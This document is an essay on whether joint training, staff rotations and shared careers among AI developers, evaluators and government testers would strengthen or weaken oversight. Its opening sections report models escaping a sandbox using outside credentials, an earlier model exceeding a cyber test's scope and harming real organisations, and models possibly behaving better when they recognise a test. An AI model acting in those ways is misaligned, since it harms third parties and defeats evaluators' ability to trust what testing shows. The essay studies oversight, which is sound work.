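# Building a shared professional culture among AI developers, evaluators and government testers

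## The three groups and what they would share

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do, how they behave and what harm they could cause. Three groups evaluate the most advanced models. Developers test the models they build. Independent evaluators test models from outside these companies, or review the developers' safety claims. Government testers do similar work for the state. Their methods overlap heavily. All three groups use red-teaming, for instance, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. But the testers have different employers and duties, and they have no common licence, like the one accountants hold, to mark them as members of one occupation.

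A shared professional culture would involve joint training, temporary staff exchanges and careers that span AI developers, evaluators and government testers. Testers in all three groups would then understand one another more easily and hold models to the same standards. The risk is that outsiders who train with a developer's staff, and may hope to join them, become slower to criticise the company.

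### One model and its testers

Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how the work divides. Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026 together with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards against misuse. Before the release, Anthropic's staff ran Mythos through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, where most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Three outside bodies also tested the underlying model before release: METR, the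 UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Frontier Design.

Anthropic's risk staff judge whether a model is safe enough to release and what safeguards it needs. They answer to the company's management and apply its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets precautions for specified levels of capability. They see far more than anyone outside, including monitoring data from training, transcripts of internal use and interpretability research, which examines the computations inside the model. Anthropic cut some passages from the public version of an April 2026 risk document, but let its technical employees and an internal Stress-Testing Team read them and promised to show them to some external reviewers. In-house testers can also correct a fault during training, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, which adds that much testing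 still happens inside the developers.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a non-profit that describes its purpose as informing the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) also lists company risk management and government risk tracking as uses for its work. METR cannot compel developers to cooperate, so its access depends on what each company agrees to show. It tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. It found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, and thought the model probably could not fully automate research at Anthropic, but was not sure. Part of its evidence was Anthropic's own account of results on internal benchmarks. These details come from the system card, the developer's published record of a model's tests, which is quoted at length in *Fable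 and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi.

METR has seen more on other occasions, including an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which METR (2026) reviewed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* credits Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with giving it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier engagements. As recently as January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of outside testing, reported that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained its model. It also reported that evaluation organisations generally rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Apollo Research, a smaller evaluator that concentrates on deception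 by models, works under the same general conditions.

AISI is the largest of the government testers for which figures are available. Britain set it up in November 2023, and the page for Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its job is to give governments an empirical understanding of AI safety. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) listed checking companies' claims and acting as a constructive partner to developers among the benefits of outside testing, and judged the science too immature for testers to certify any system as safe. State testers can also draw on intelligence and security expertise. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that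 AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre in building its recent simulated networks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest of these networks in every completed run.

AISI answers to ministers, and its leaders wrote to the prime minister on 30 November 2026. According to Inc. Russia (2026), they drew partly on data OpenAI and Anthropic had shared, and warned that governments may learn late what the strongest models can do, because companies use them internally for months before release. AISI cannot compel earlier disclosure. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) notes that it has no regulatory power and receives no information about how developers train their leading models.

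Even AISI's access to finished models is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, citing the Financial Times. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. Later that month Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that both companies might withhold new models from the institute. By November AISI was again testing models from both.

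The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. CAISI has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Unlike CAISI, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Its technical role can be narrower than its legal one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten government institutes, and uses the EU AI Office as its example of a member that ran tests others had designed. Kenya's institute wrote tasks for one exercise, but there is no record that it ran any model itself.

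### A small field

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. AISI reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, and CAISI had substantially fewer resources. Newer figures, published by The New York Times in May 2026, do not contradict the estimate. The newspaper counted roughly 100 employees at AISI, and put AISI's government backing at £360 million and CAISI's funding for the year at about US$10 million. All these headcounts are approximate, and the two for AISI may cover different categories of staff.

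No comparable count exists for the developers' own testers, but Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors generally have a fraction of the developers' staff, computing budget and specialised tools. They usually have a few weeks for an assessment, sometimes days. Because the numbers are small, one training programme could reach a large part of the field, but sending five people from Apollo Research on exchange to another organisation would remove between a quarter and a third of its staff.

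### What a shared culture would consist of

A professional culture is the set of standards, habits and obligations that members of an occupation expect of one another, whoever employs them. Professional identity is a person's sense of belonging to the occupation and of having obligations to its standards as well as to an employer. Financial auditing is the usual model. In principle, an auditor's duties to investors and the public override obligations to the client who pays the fee, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have a similar duty to users and the public. For a tester of AI models, such a culture might include an obligation to disclose a failed test or to state what a developer refused to show.

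Joint training means staff from different groups taking courses or doing exercises together. For example, testers from Anthropic, METR and AISI might grade the same transcripts of a model's behaviour and then debate the cases where their grades differ. A rotation is a planned, temporary move to another post or organisation. It is a secondment if the home employer continues to employ the person. A common career track is a sequence of posts, training and credentials that all three groups recognise when they hire and promote. Two years at a government institute would then help a person's prospects at a developer, and vice versa.

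None of this requires a shared employer, and having one can work against professional duty. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Boeing employees to represent its interests in certifying the 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. These representatives had a formal duty to the regulator, but Boeing still controlled their jobs. In internal surveys that Brundage and colleagues cite, 39% of them perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns.

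A professional culture also covers more than a technical standard does. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND and other organisations founded in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. These cover access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. A tester could meet every condition and still see nothing wrong in keeping quiet about a doubtful result. Professional obligations matter most in cases like this, which the written standard does not cover.

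Friendship networks are harder to tell apart from a profession, because the field is small and people already move between its organizations. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, was head of safety at CAISI from 2024 to 2026, and now leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A career like this can produce trust and mutual understanding without any common training. But only people who know one another share that trust, so a newcomer at another institute gains little from it, and friends have no agreed procedure for dealing with a friend who breaks the rules. A profession holds strangers to the same expectations and has some means of enforcing them.

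### The proposal as a chain of claims

The case for joint training, rotations and common careers rests on three claims:

1. Joint training and exchange create common standards, and some loyalty to the occupation alongside loyalty to the employer.
2. Those standards and loyalties improve communication between the groups, and improve the testing itself.
3. Outsiders remain willing to report findings that a developer does not want to hear.

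Testers with common standards would reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring this agreement, which they call inter-rater reliability. It was missing in the case of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress, and Anthropic said that internal use of the model did not have that effect. Mowshowitz objected that nobody could confidently rule out a doubling, because the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The dispute was about how much certainty a safety claim needs, and a profession can settle that kind of question before a particular product is at stake.

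Common standards would plausibly improve communication, but people who agree can still be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic and AISI published separate reports on the same day in October 2026. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being tested. Shared methods might have helped the two sides design an experiment to settle the question. But if they had also shared assumptions, both might have reached the same wrong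 explanation, an example of correlated error, in which reviewers who think alike tend to miss the same faults.

The last claim is about independence. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluators as those who can exercise their own judgement over methods and interpretation, and can communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing and model access. They also need the practical means to run and repeat tests, and institutions that last. There is some evidence that evaluators can report independently under present arrangements. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It objected to the size and framing of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on, and to an argument that overlooked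 the possibility of substantial acceleration. METR published these criticisms even though it depended on Anthropic for access to later models. Brundage and colleagues warn that such dependence puts implicit pressure on evaluators to soften what they publish, and one critical review cannot show how often they do so.

Success with the earlier claims could also undermine this one. Training and exchange work by making people identify with one another. Overseers who identify with the people they oversee may adopt their outlook, even without a bribe or job offer. This is called cultural capture.

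There is less evidence from AI for the later steps in the chain. Interviews and employment records can show whether testers agree and where they have worked. It is much harder to find out whether shared training improves testing, because that would take many evaluations by people with and without the training, and some later knowledge of the faults each missed. AISI is only three years old, developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a leading developer's safety culture. Accounting, banking, defence and nuclear inspection have much longer records of overseers who rotated, changed sides or worked for years beside the people they inspected. But overseers in those fields often have the support of mandatory audits, standard terms or a regulator. A bank cannot turn its examiners away as Anthropic turned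 AISI away in September 2026, so examiners who kept their independence through a shared career may have had protection that AI evaluators lack.

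## How shared training and careers could strengthen or weaken oversight

Organisations that share courses, professional networks and a pool of staff tend to become alike. The best-known explanation is in *The iron cage revisited* (1983), where the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell described three pressures towards sameness. Laws and funders can force organisations to adopt the same practices. Organisations that are unsure what works copy one another. And professionals with the same education and networks take the same habits to whoever employs them, which DiMaggio and Powell called normative pressure. Joint training, rotations and common career tracks would all add to normative pressure.

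Organisations can become alike without anyone intending it, and the change need not be an improvement. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts what DiMaggio and Powell saw at WNET, a New York public television station with many small, self-managing departments. When the station faced deep budget cuts, consultants recommended a more top-down structure to make it seem modern. WNET ended up looking like any other broadcaster, which did not necessarily make its programmes better.

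In a lecture forty years after the paper, Powell (2023) summarised the conditions under which organisations become alike. Fierce competition over performance makes organisations in the same niche alike even without the influence of professions. Where competition is weaker, organisations may still converge if they belong to a well-structured field and one of three other conditions holds: they face common regulation, they cannot easily tell success from failure, or their staff are building or certifying a profession. AI testers have trouble telling success from failure. If METR finds no dangerous capability in a model, the model may have none or METR may have looked in the wrong place, and the test result alone does not show which. Testers therefore have good reason to borrow methods from whoever has the best reputation. A joint course would spread those methods faster, whether or not they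 were good.

According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, DiMaggio and Powell also hypothesised that organisations become more alike when they hire based on academic credentials, but did not test this.

### Loyalty to more than an employer

Testers need beliefs or loyalties that hold up when an employer would prefer silence, because common methods would not make them report an unwelcome result. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) thought that some groups of experts, which he called epistemic communities, have such beliefs or loyalties. These communities are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, criteria for valid knowledge, and a practical aim.

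AI testers might share the value that the public should learn of serious risks, and the causal belief that models behave better when they recognise a test. As a shared test of validity, they might agree on how many failed attempts justify concluding that a model cannot do something. A certificate alone would not produce this agreement. Haas's example was that economists form a profession, while Keynesian economists, who also agree on what governments should do and why, may form an epistemic community.

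Haas argued that shared professional beliefs could outweigh the temptation to give advice that pleases superiors or advances a career. During the dispute over damage to the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists who worked for a company stood by their scientific conclusions even though these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. Their position closely resembles that of a safety tester at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though this is a single case. Another study in the same special issue, on the economists behind the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War, is less encouraging for a field as commercially contested as AI. Haas reported that these economists could agree only on matters removed from political conflict.

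Members of these communities also give each other moral support for unpopular views, which would help a tester under pressure from management. But they find it harder to recant views they have held together, so a shared mistake would be harder to abandon, and Haas accepted that a consensus among experts can be wrong. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that research on the theory had barely moved beyond the 1992 volume, and that most of it dealt narrowly with groups of scientists.

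The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton argued in 2005 that a worker's identity is the ideal motivator where effort is hard to observe or reward, as in the army. Their example was the US military academy at West Point, which sets out to change how its cadets see themselves. Effort is also hard to observe in testing. A reader of Anthropic's published results can see how many scenarios its staff ran Mythos 5.2 through, but not how hard they tried to make it fail. Testers who think of themselves as members of a demanding profession might try hard even when others can't see their effort.

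Outside evaluators and developers' own testers could share a professional identity without giving up their existing loyalties. Since the early 1990s, the psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio have developed a theory of common group identity. People tend to favour members of their own group, so if two groups come to see themselves as one larger group, each extends that favour to the other. Gaertner and Dovidio also allowed for a dual identity, in which people keep their original group and see it as part of the larger one. A METR researcher would keep METR's duty to inform the public while regarding Anthropic's testers as fellow evaluators. For oversight this looks safer than merging the groups, because the outsider keeps a role that includes criticism. But Gaertner and Dovidio were trying to reduce bias and hostility between groups, and oversight can also suffer when the overseer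 is not wary enough.

### Who would control the work

Somebody would have to write the common curriculum and decide who has passed. Powell now sees gaps in the 1983 paper, including the question of what happens when different groups of professionals clash. *The System of Professions* (1988), by Andrew Abbott, another sociologist, is about such clashes. Abbott argues that occupations compete for jurisdiction, meaning accepted control over a kind of work, in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. In his account, they rely mainly on abstract knowledge, because it lets one occupation redefine another's problems as its own.

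Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor classifies a complaint, reasons about what would help and prescribes a treatment. In AI testing, diagnosis means establishing what a model can do or has done, inference means deciding what the results imply about risk, and treatment means retraining the model, adding safeguards or holding back its release. Outsiders now do a good deal of the diagnosis, while developers control nearly all the treatment. The groups are most likely to compete over inference. In the argument over whether Mythos 5.2 had doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress, for example, both sides started from the same estimate but disagreed about what it implied.

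Several occupations could claim this work. Machine-learning researchers know how models work. Security specialists have long attacked systems to protect them, and AISI has already drawn on the National Cyber Security Centre's expertise. Accountants have licences and established rules on independence, but would have to learn about models almost from scratch. Specialists in educational and psychological testing know how to check whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Each occupation would teach a different course. If the developers' researchers wrote the course, they might well define competence as experience with a developer's internal tools, a standard most outsiders would not meet.

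Rotations could work against such a monopoly. Abbott observed that boundaries between occupations blur in the workplace, where people pick up their colleagues' skills whatever their titles. A formal credential would sharpen those boundaries again and keep some capable people out.

### How closeness can dull criticism

In the two decades before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators generally took the positions that banks favoured. Traditional theories of regulatory capture explain this kind of behaviour by self-interest, such as bribes or the hope of a job. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor Kwak (2014) thought this explanation incomplete, because many officials may have sincerely believed that freer markets served the public. He argued that they found this view so persuasive because people more readily accept the views of those they see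 as members of their own group, look up to or know.

Regulators can come to identify with the firms they oversee. In 2010, staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau were visiting a large financial institution when one of its executives introduced himself to someone he took for a visitor. "No, I'm one of you," the person said, and explained that they worked for a bank regulator. Such regulators usually keep a team on site at the largest institutions. Movement between jobs has a similar effect. Kwak cited a New York Times report that 148 former employees of financial regulators had registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010, and argued that regulators and industry representatives were the same people at different points in their careers. A shared career track for AI testers would deliberately create the same overlap.

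Status mattered most where regulators could not judge a question for themselves. When banks wanted to use new statistical models to calculate how much capital they needed, regulators who might not understand the mathematics had to choose between an old rule that everyone knew was crude and a theory that famous economists supported. Evaluators can face a similar choice when a developer's researchers interpret the inner workings of a model that nobody outside the company has examined.

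Personal relationships can influence people even when they have equal status. In a study Kwak cites, supermarket cashiers' productivity depended on that of the colleagues directly behind them, who could watch them work, but not when their shifts rarely overlapped. Kwak inferred that people care what those they will meet again think of them. An evaluator back from six months at a developer has many more such people to consider when drafting a critical report.

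Kwak expected cultural capture to be strongest where overseers resemble the industry's representatives and know many of them, where the industry has prestige and a social purpose that overseers can share, and where the issues are highly technical. AI testing fits this description closely. People's motives for becoming overseers may protect against capture. Kwak contrasted bank regulators with staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment and so identify less with the companies they regulate. Many evaluators likewise enter the field because they worry about dangerous AI. But many of the developers' safety staff share that motive, which gives evaluators a reason to trust them.

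Cultural capture is hard to prove because people can nearly always give respectable reasons for their beliefs, and Kwak conceded that in most cases nobody could show it had decided an outcome. The underlying habits of mind are also much older than the deregulation he was trying to explain, though he suggested that they had become more important as finance grew more complex and the gap between bankers' and officials' pay widened.

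Kwak wanted to keep close contact because it also helps overseers get information and cooperation. He suggested recruiting regulators from a wider range of backgrounds, appointing devil's advocates inside agencies and having outsiders review the evidence behind decisions. But an outside critic may achieve little alone. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. Senior figures criticised him, and the Federal Reserve did not change its policy.

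A common career track could make wider recruitment harder. If AISI, METR and OpenAI all required the same course and the same two years of experience, their candidates would be more likely to agree with each other. The proposal would be safer if people could still enter the profession by several routes, including some that did not involve working for a developer.

### The prospect of a job with a developer

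A shared career track also gives testers a material reason to be lenient. An AISI researcher who hopes to join Google DeepMind in two years may not want to embarrass the company now. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, which bars people from working for a company for some time after overseeing it.

The economist Yeon-Koo Che gave reasons for caution about such bans in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion* (1995). In his model, regulators decide how much effort to put into acquiring expertise and monitoring firms, and their agency cannot fully observe that effort. If firms value the same expertise, the prospect of working for them rewards effort that a public salary does not. Even the chance to collude can encourage monitoring, because regulators must first find something that a firm would want them to conceal. An agency may therefore do better to tolerate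 some collusion than to eliminate it, provided that the benefit of the extra effort exceeds the harm from the collusion.

Whether the prospect of working for a developer makes AI testers more or less rigorous depends largely on what developers hire for. A tester who finds a subtle flaw in a model publicly demonstrates skill. If developers want that skill, the METR staff who exposed the weak argument in Anthropic's risk report may have improved their job prospects there. But developers might prefer agreeable colleagues. They might also pay most for knowledge of how to get a model through an evaluation, which would encourage testers to learn that instead of how to find flaws. Offending one developer does less harm to a tester's career if its rivals are also hiring, but the field has only a few large developers.

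Cooling-off periods would do less to prevent cultural capture. Kwak pointed out that regulators' social connections with former colleagues in industry can influence even those who don't want to move there themselves. He also thought sincere belief was harder to change than self-interest, because a self-interested regulator would at least accept a better offer from another side.

### When two reviewers miss the same fault

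Reviewers who are honest and under no pressure can still fail together. Suppose two reviewers examine a model, and each has probability *p* of missing a particular fault. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one reviewer's miss gives no information about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same faults. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

The term p² is the chance that both reviewers miss the fault when their errors are independent. The rest, rp(1 − p), is what correlation adds to that chance. It is the covariance of the reviewers' scores when a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, because each score has variance p(1 − p) and the correlation between them is r. The values of *p* and *r* below are invented for illustration.

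| Reviewers | Each misses (p) | Correlation (r) | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint training, independent errors | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| No joint training, correlated errors | 20% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Joint training, correlated errors | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| Joint training, break-even correlation | 10% | 1/3 | 4% |

In this example, training halves each reviewer's miss rate, yet the trained pair with a correlation of 0.5 still lets through more faults than two untrained, independent reviewers. Training helps only if the correlation stays below one third. That limit is lower when training improves skill less. If training reduced each reviewer's miss rate from 20% to 15%, the break-even correlation would be about 0.14.

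However, reviewers may not be independent even before joint training. Testers at METR, AISI and Anthropic already read much of the same research, and some have worked for the same employers. If two reviewers each missed 20% of faults and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would miss the same 12% of faults. Training that halved each reviewer's miss rate to 10% would then help even if the correlation rose to 1, because the joint rate would fall to 10%. With these miss rates, training cannot increase the share of faults that both reviewers miss if the starting correlation is at least 0.375. The case against common training is therefore strongest for reviewers who think differently now, such as a security specialist and a machine-learning researcher.

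Shared training need not raise the correlation between reviewers' misses. A course could teach everyone the same rules for recording and reporting results, while each organisation kept its own ways of looking for faults. If two reviewers deliberately looked for the faults the other tended to miss, the correlation, *r*, could even be negative. If each missed 20% of faults (*p* = 20%), an *r* of −0.25 would mean that they never missed the same one.

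The formula leaves out false alarms, which common standards might also reduce. It also assumes that reviewers report every fault they find. A fairly small loss of candour could therefore cancel a large gain in skill. If training raises the share of faults a reviewer detects from 80% to 90%, but the reviewer keeps quiet about one in nine of those detected, the share reported is still 80%.

### What would tell the theories apart

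All these theories are plausible, and several could be true at once. They predict different behaviour from testers after joint training or a period working in another organisation.

| Theory | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| DiMaggio and Powell: common education and networks | Organisations adopt similar methods, whether or not they find more faults | Methods remain as varied as before |
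| Haas: epistemic communities | Testers keep to a common view when it costs their employer, and reconsider it when evidence undermines it | Testers divide by employer once commercial interests are at stake |
| Gaertner and Dovidio: dual identity | Outsiders cooperate more without losing their attachment to their own organisation | Cooperation improves only when that attachment weakens |
| Abbott: competition for control | Groups fight over the curriculum and the credential | Groups readily accept a rival's curriculum |
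| Kwak: cultural capture | Closer contact makes overseers more lenient, including those who do not want an industry job | Leniency disappears once a job is out of reach |
| Che: rewards for skill | Testers who hope to move work harder, and developers hire the best fault-finders | Developers prefer lenient or unskilled testers |

Researchers could test shared training by planting known faults in models and comparing what pairs of testers find with and without the training. This would let them estimate both *p* and *r*. It would be a better test than measuring agreement among testers, which could rise through either useful training or conformity. To learn about candour, researchers would also need to compare what testers found with what they published.

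Timing could help separate the effects of job prospects from those of friendships. A tester bargaining for a job would probably become lenient towards one developer, mostly in the period before moving there. Leniency from cultural capture would probably grow with contact and persist when no job is available. Employment records can still be ambiguous. If a developer hires the evaluator who found the most faults in its models, it may be rewarding skill, as in Che's model, or removing a critic.

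## What interviews and surveys show about agreement among the groups

In surveys and interviews, AI testers agree on many aspects of how to run an evaluation. They agree less on who should check their work, set their standards or decide who is qualified. Researchers have rarely examined whether testers at developers, independent evaluators and government institutes see themselves as members of one profession.

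### Agreement on good practice

The most direct evidence comes from Evals-Consensus, an initiative that used the Delphi method, in which experts rate a list of proposals, see how others rated them and why, and then rate them again. Organisers usually keep answers anonymous so that experts can change their minds without deferring to a famous colleague.

In 2026 Evals-Consensus put 32 candidate practices to 121 participants in four groups, which included AI developers, government bodies and auditors. The participants reached consensus on 27. According to the newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the resulting guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, and individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

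Whether 27 out of 32 is impressive depends on how much agreement counts as consensus. For some of its questions, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts, required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% to match the median exactly. Even a rule this strict can hide a split between groups if it applies to the panel as a whole. In a panel of 121, a practice could pass with the support of 109 people, just over 90%, even if the other 12 were a single group that unanimously opposed it.

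The groups in the Evals-Consensus study disagreed about two practices. Developers favoured pilots, or small trial runs, but not readiness checks that outsiders could verify. Government bodies favoured both, and auditors disliked both. Developers may prefer pilots because they can run them privately, while an externally verifiable check gives someone else a say in whether the work is good enough to proceed. Auditors may object to anything that uses up their limited time with a model. The ratings cannot confirm either explanation. Government bodies and auditors disagreed with each other on both practices, and each agreed with developers on one, so the split was not simply between developers and outsiders.

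The participants were not a random sample of testers. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) told readers they could propose themselves on the project's website. People who volunteer for a consensus exercise probably value consensus more than colleagues who don't. The organisers registered their protocol in advance, which makes it harder to change the rules after seeing the results but does not correct for who took part.

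According to an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), much of the systematic review that fed into the study relied on subjective judgement, although two reviewers worked on each step to reduce bias. The review may also have under-represented emerging or marginal perspectives, and any practice it overlooked had less chance of coming to a vote.

Government testers have also sought agreement among themselves. Their international network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST announced in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The points of agreement in AISI's summary include two that few testers at a developer would object to: evaluators should specify what they want to find out before they build or run a test, and others should in principle be able to repeat it.

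Disclosure is harder to agree on because developers can lose something by it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) expects disclosure norms to vary because developers, outside evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers have different positions and interests. It still tries to set out principles for all of them. Independent evaluators made firmer demands in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists eight founding members, none of which is a leading AI developer, and reports that the European AI Office endorsed the standard's key provisions. Evaluators and at least one government body therefore agree on terms that developers would have to grant.

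### A profession without settled boundaries

Members of a profession also need some agreement on what their work is and what they must know to do it. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, looked for such agreement in AI assurance, the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy AI systems are. Assurance includes testing the most advanced models and more ordinary work such as checking hiring software for bias. The researchers, from the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, interviewed 15 people with experience in outside auditing, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification.

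The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance exists to check claims about AI systems and the organisations behind them. They also agreed that it requires technical knowledge, an understanding of law and policy, and experience of risk management. But their answers about core skills and daily practice varied so widely that the researchers found no coherent set of activities to call AI assurance. The interviewees also disagreed about the word "audit". Several with experience in fields such as financial services wanted to reserve it for work with defined standards, relationships and consequences, while others used it as convenient shorthand with clients.

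Published research on AI audits has a similar gap. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so some of this vagueness is because the field is young rather than because of bad practice.

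Participants in *Going pro?* agreed most on wanting standards developed by consensus. Yet those from several organisations each suggested that their own organisation was best placed to lead the work, as Abbott's theory of competing occupations would predict. Nearly all participants favoured some form of accreditation or certification, but they disagreed about who should provide it.

Interviewees also disagreed about whether a flawed standard is better than none. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, which compare outcomes across groups such as those defined by race or gender. One interviewee objected that the law doesn't cover a tool's overall accuracy, since a tool can treat groups equally and still be inaccurate for all of them. Some saw the law as a useful start, but others feared that inadequate standards would turn assurance into symbolic compliance and damage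 the profession's credibility. One auditor made a similar complaint about ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, saying a company could satisfy it by doing either very little or an enormous amount.

Interviewees doubted that one person could master all the relevant fields, and preferred teams of specialists who could explain their work to one another. A joint course for developers, evaluators and government testers could therefore teach a shared vocabulary without covering each specialism. It would need frequent revision as evaluation methods change. One practitioner estimated that methods for evaluating AI agents, which carry out tasks with some autonomy, were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

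Groves and colleagues thought the industry did not yet have a shared identity and would struggle to develop a cohesive one without some agreement on what practitioners should know and do. They recommended strong professional norms and an ethical culture alongside formal standards.

The interviews are most informative about outside assurance providers. The researchers did not seek out developers' in-house testers or government testers as groups, so the study cannot show whether Anthropic's staff and AISI's would give similar answers. Fifteen interviews can reveal disagreements but not how common each view is. The interviewees expected regulation and market demand to drive professionalisation, and several American states have legislated since July 2025. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026)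 reports that California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate qualified verification organisations, although developers need not use them. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Governments have begun to decide who is qualified before practitioners have agreed on it.

### Different evidence inside and outside companies

People with the same training may still reach different conclusions if their employers give them different evidence. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, found signs of this among people who build safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring method. They interviewed five benchmark developers, four in industry and one in academia, between November 2025 and January 2026.

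Participants from industry used red-teaming, product usage logs and user feedback, rather than published benchmarks, for the safety evaluations that informed their companies' decisions. They changed their tests as new problems appeared. Most outsiders can't access such logs. Companies also rarely share their internal methods, so academics and government testers can't easily learn from those methods or find their weaknesses.

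Only one of the five interviewees regularly updated a benchmark after publication. Another had planned to, but lost the incentive because nobody could tell the team whether other developers were using the benchmark. One industry interviewee thought that companies often published safety benchmarks as part of a publicity campaign and that a good or bad score had no clear consequences. Outsiders who rely on these benchmarks may therefore be using tests that their makers no longer maintain and that companies disregard when making important decisions.

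The interviewees also disagreed about the value of agreement among raters. The academic, who worked on mental health, had held repeated training sessions and group discussions to get clinical experts to label harmful answers consistently, and said even clinicians struggled to identify harm in their own field. He and one industry interviewee saw disagreement among raters as an obstacle to a useful test. Another industry interviewee thought it was informative, because stereotypes that cause offence in one country may not exist in another, and wanted benchmarks to cover the full range of views.

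Joint training in applying the same definitions would clearly help if METR and Anthropic staff disagree about whether a model escaped its sandbox, but it might hide a real difference in values if they disagree about how much harm an answer does. The profession could require testers to report such disagreements along with the score.

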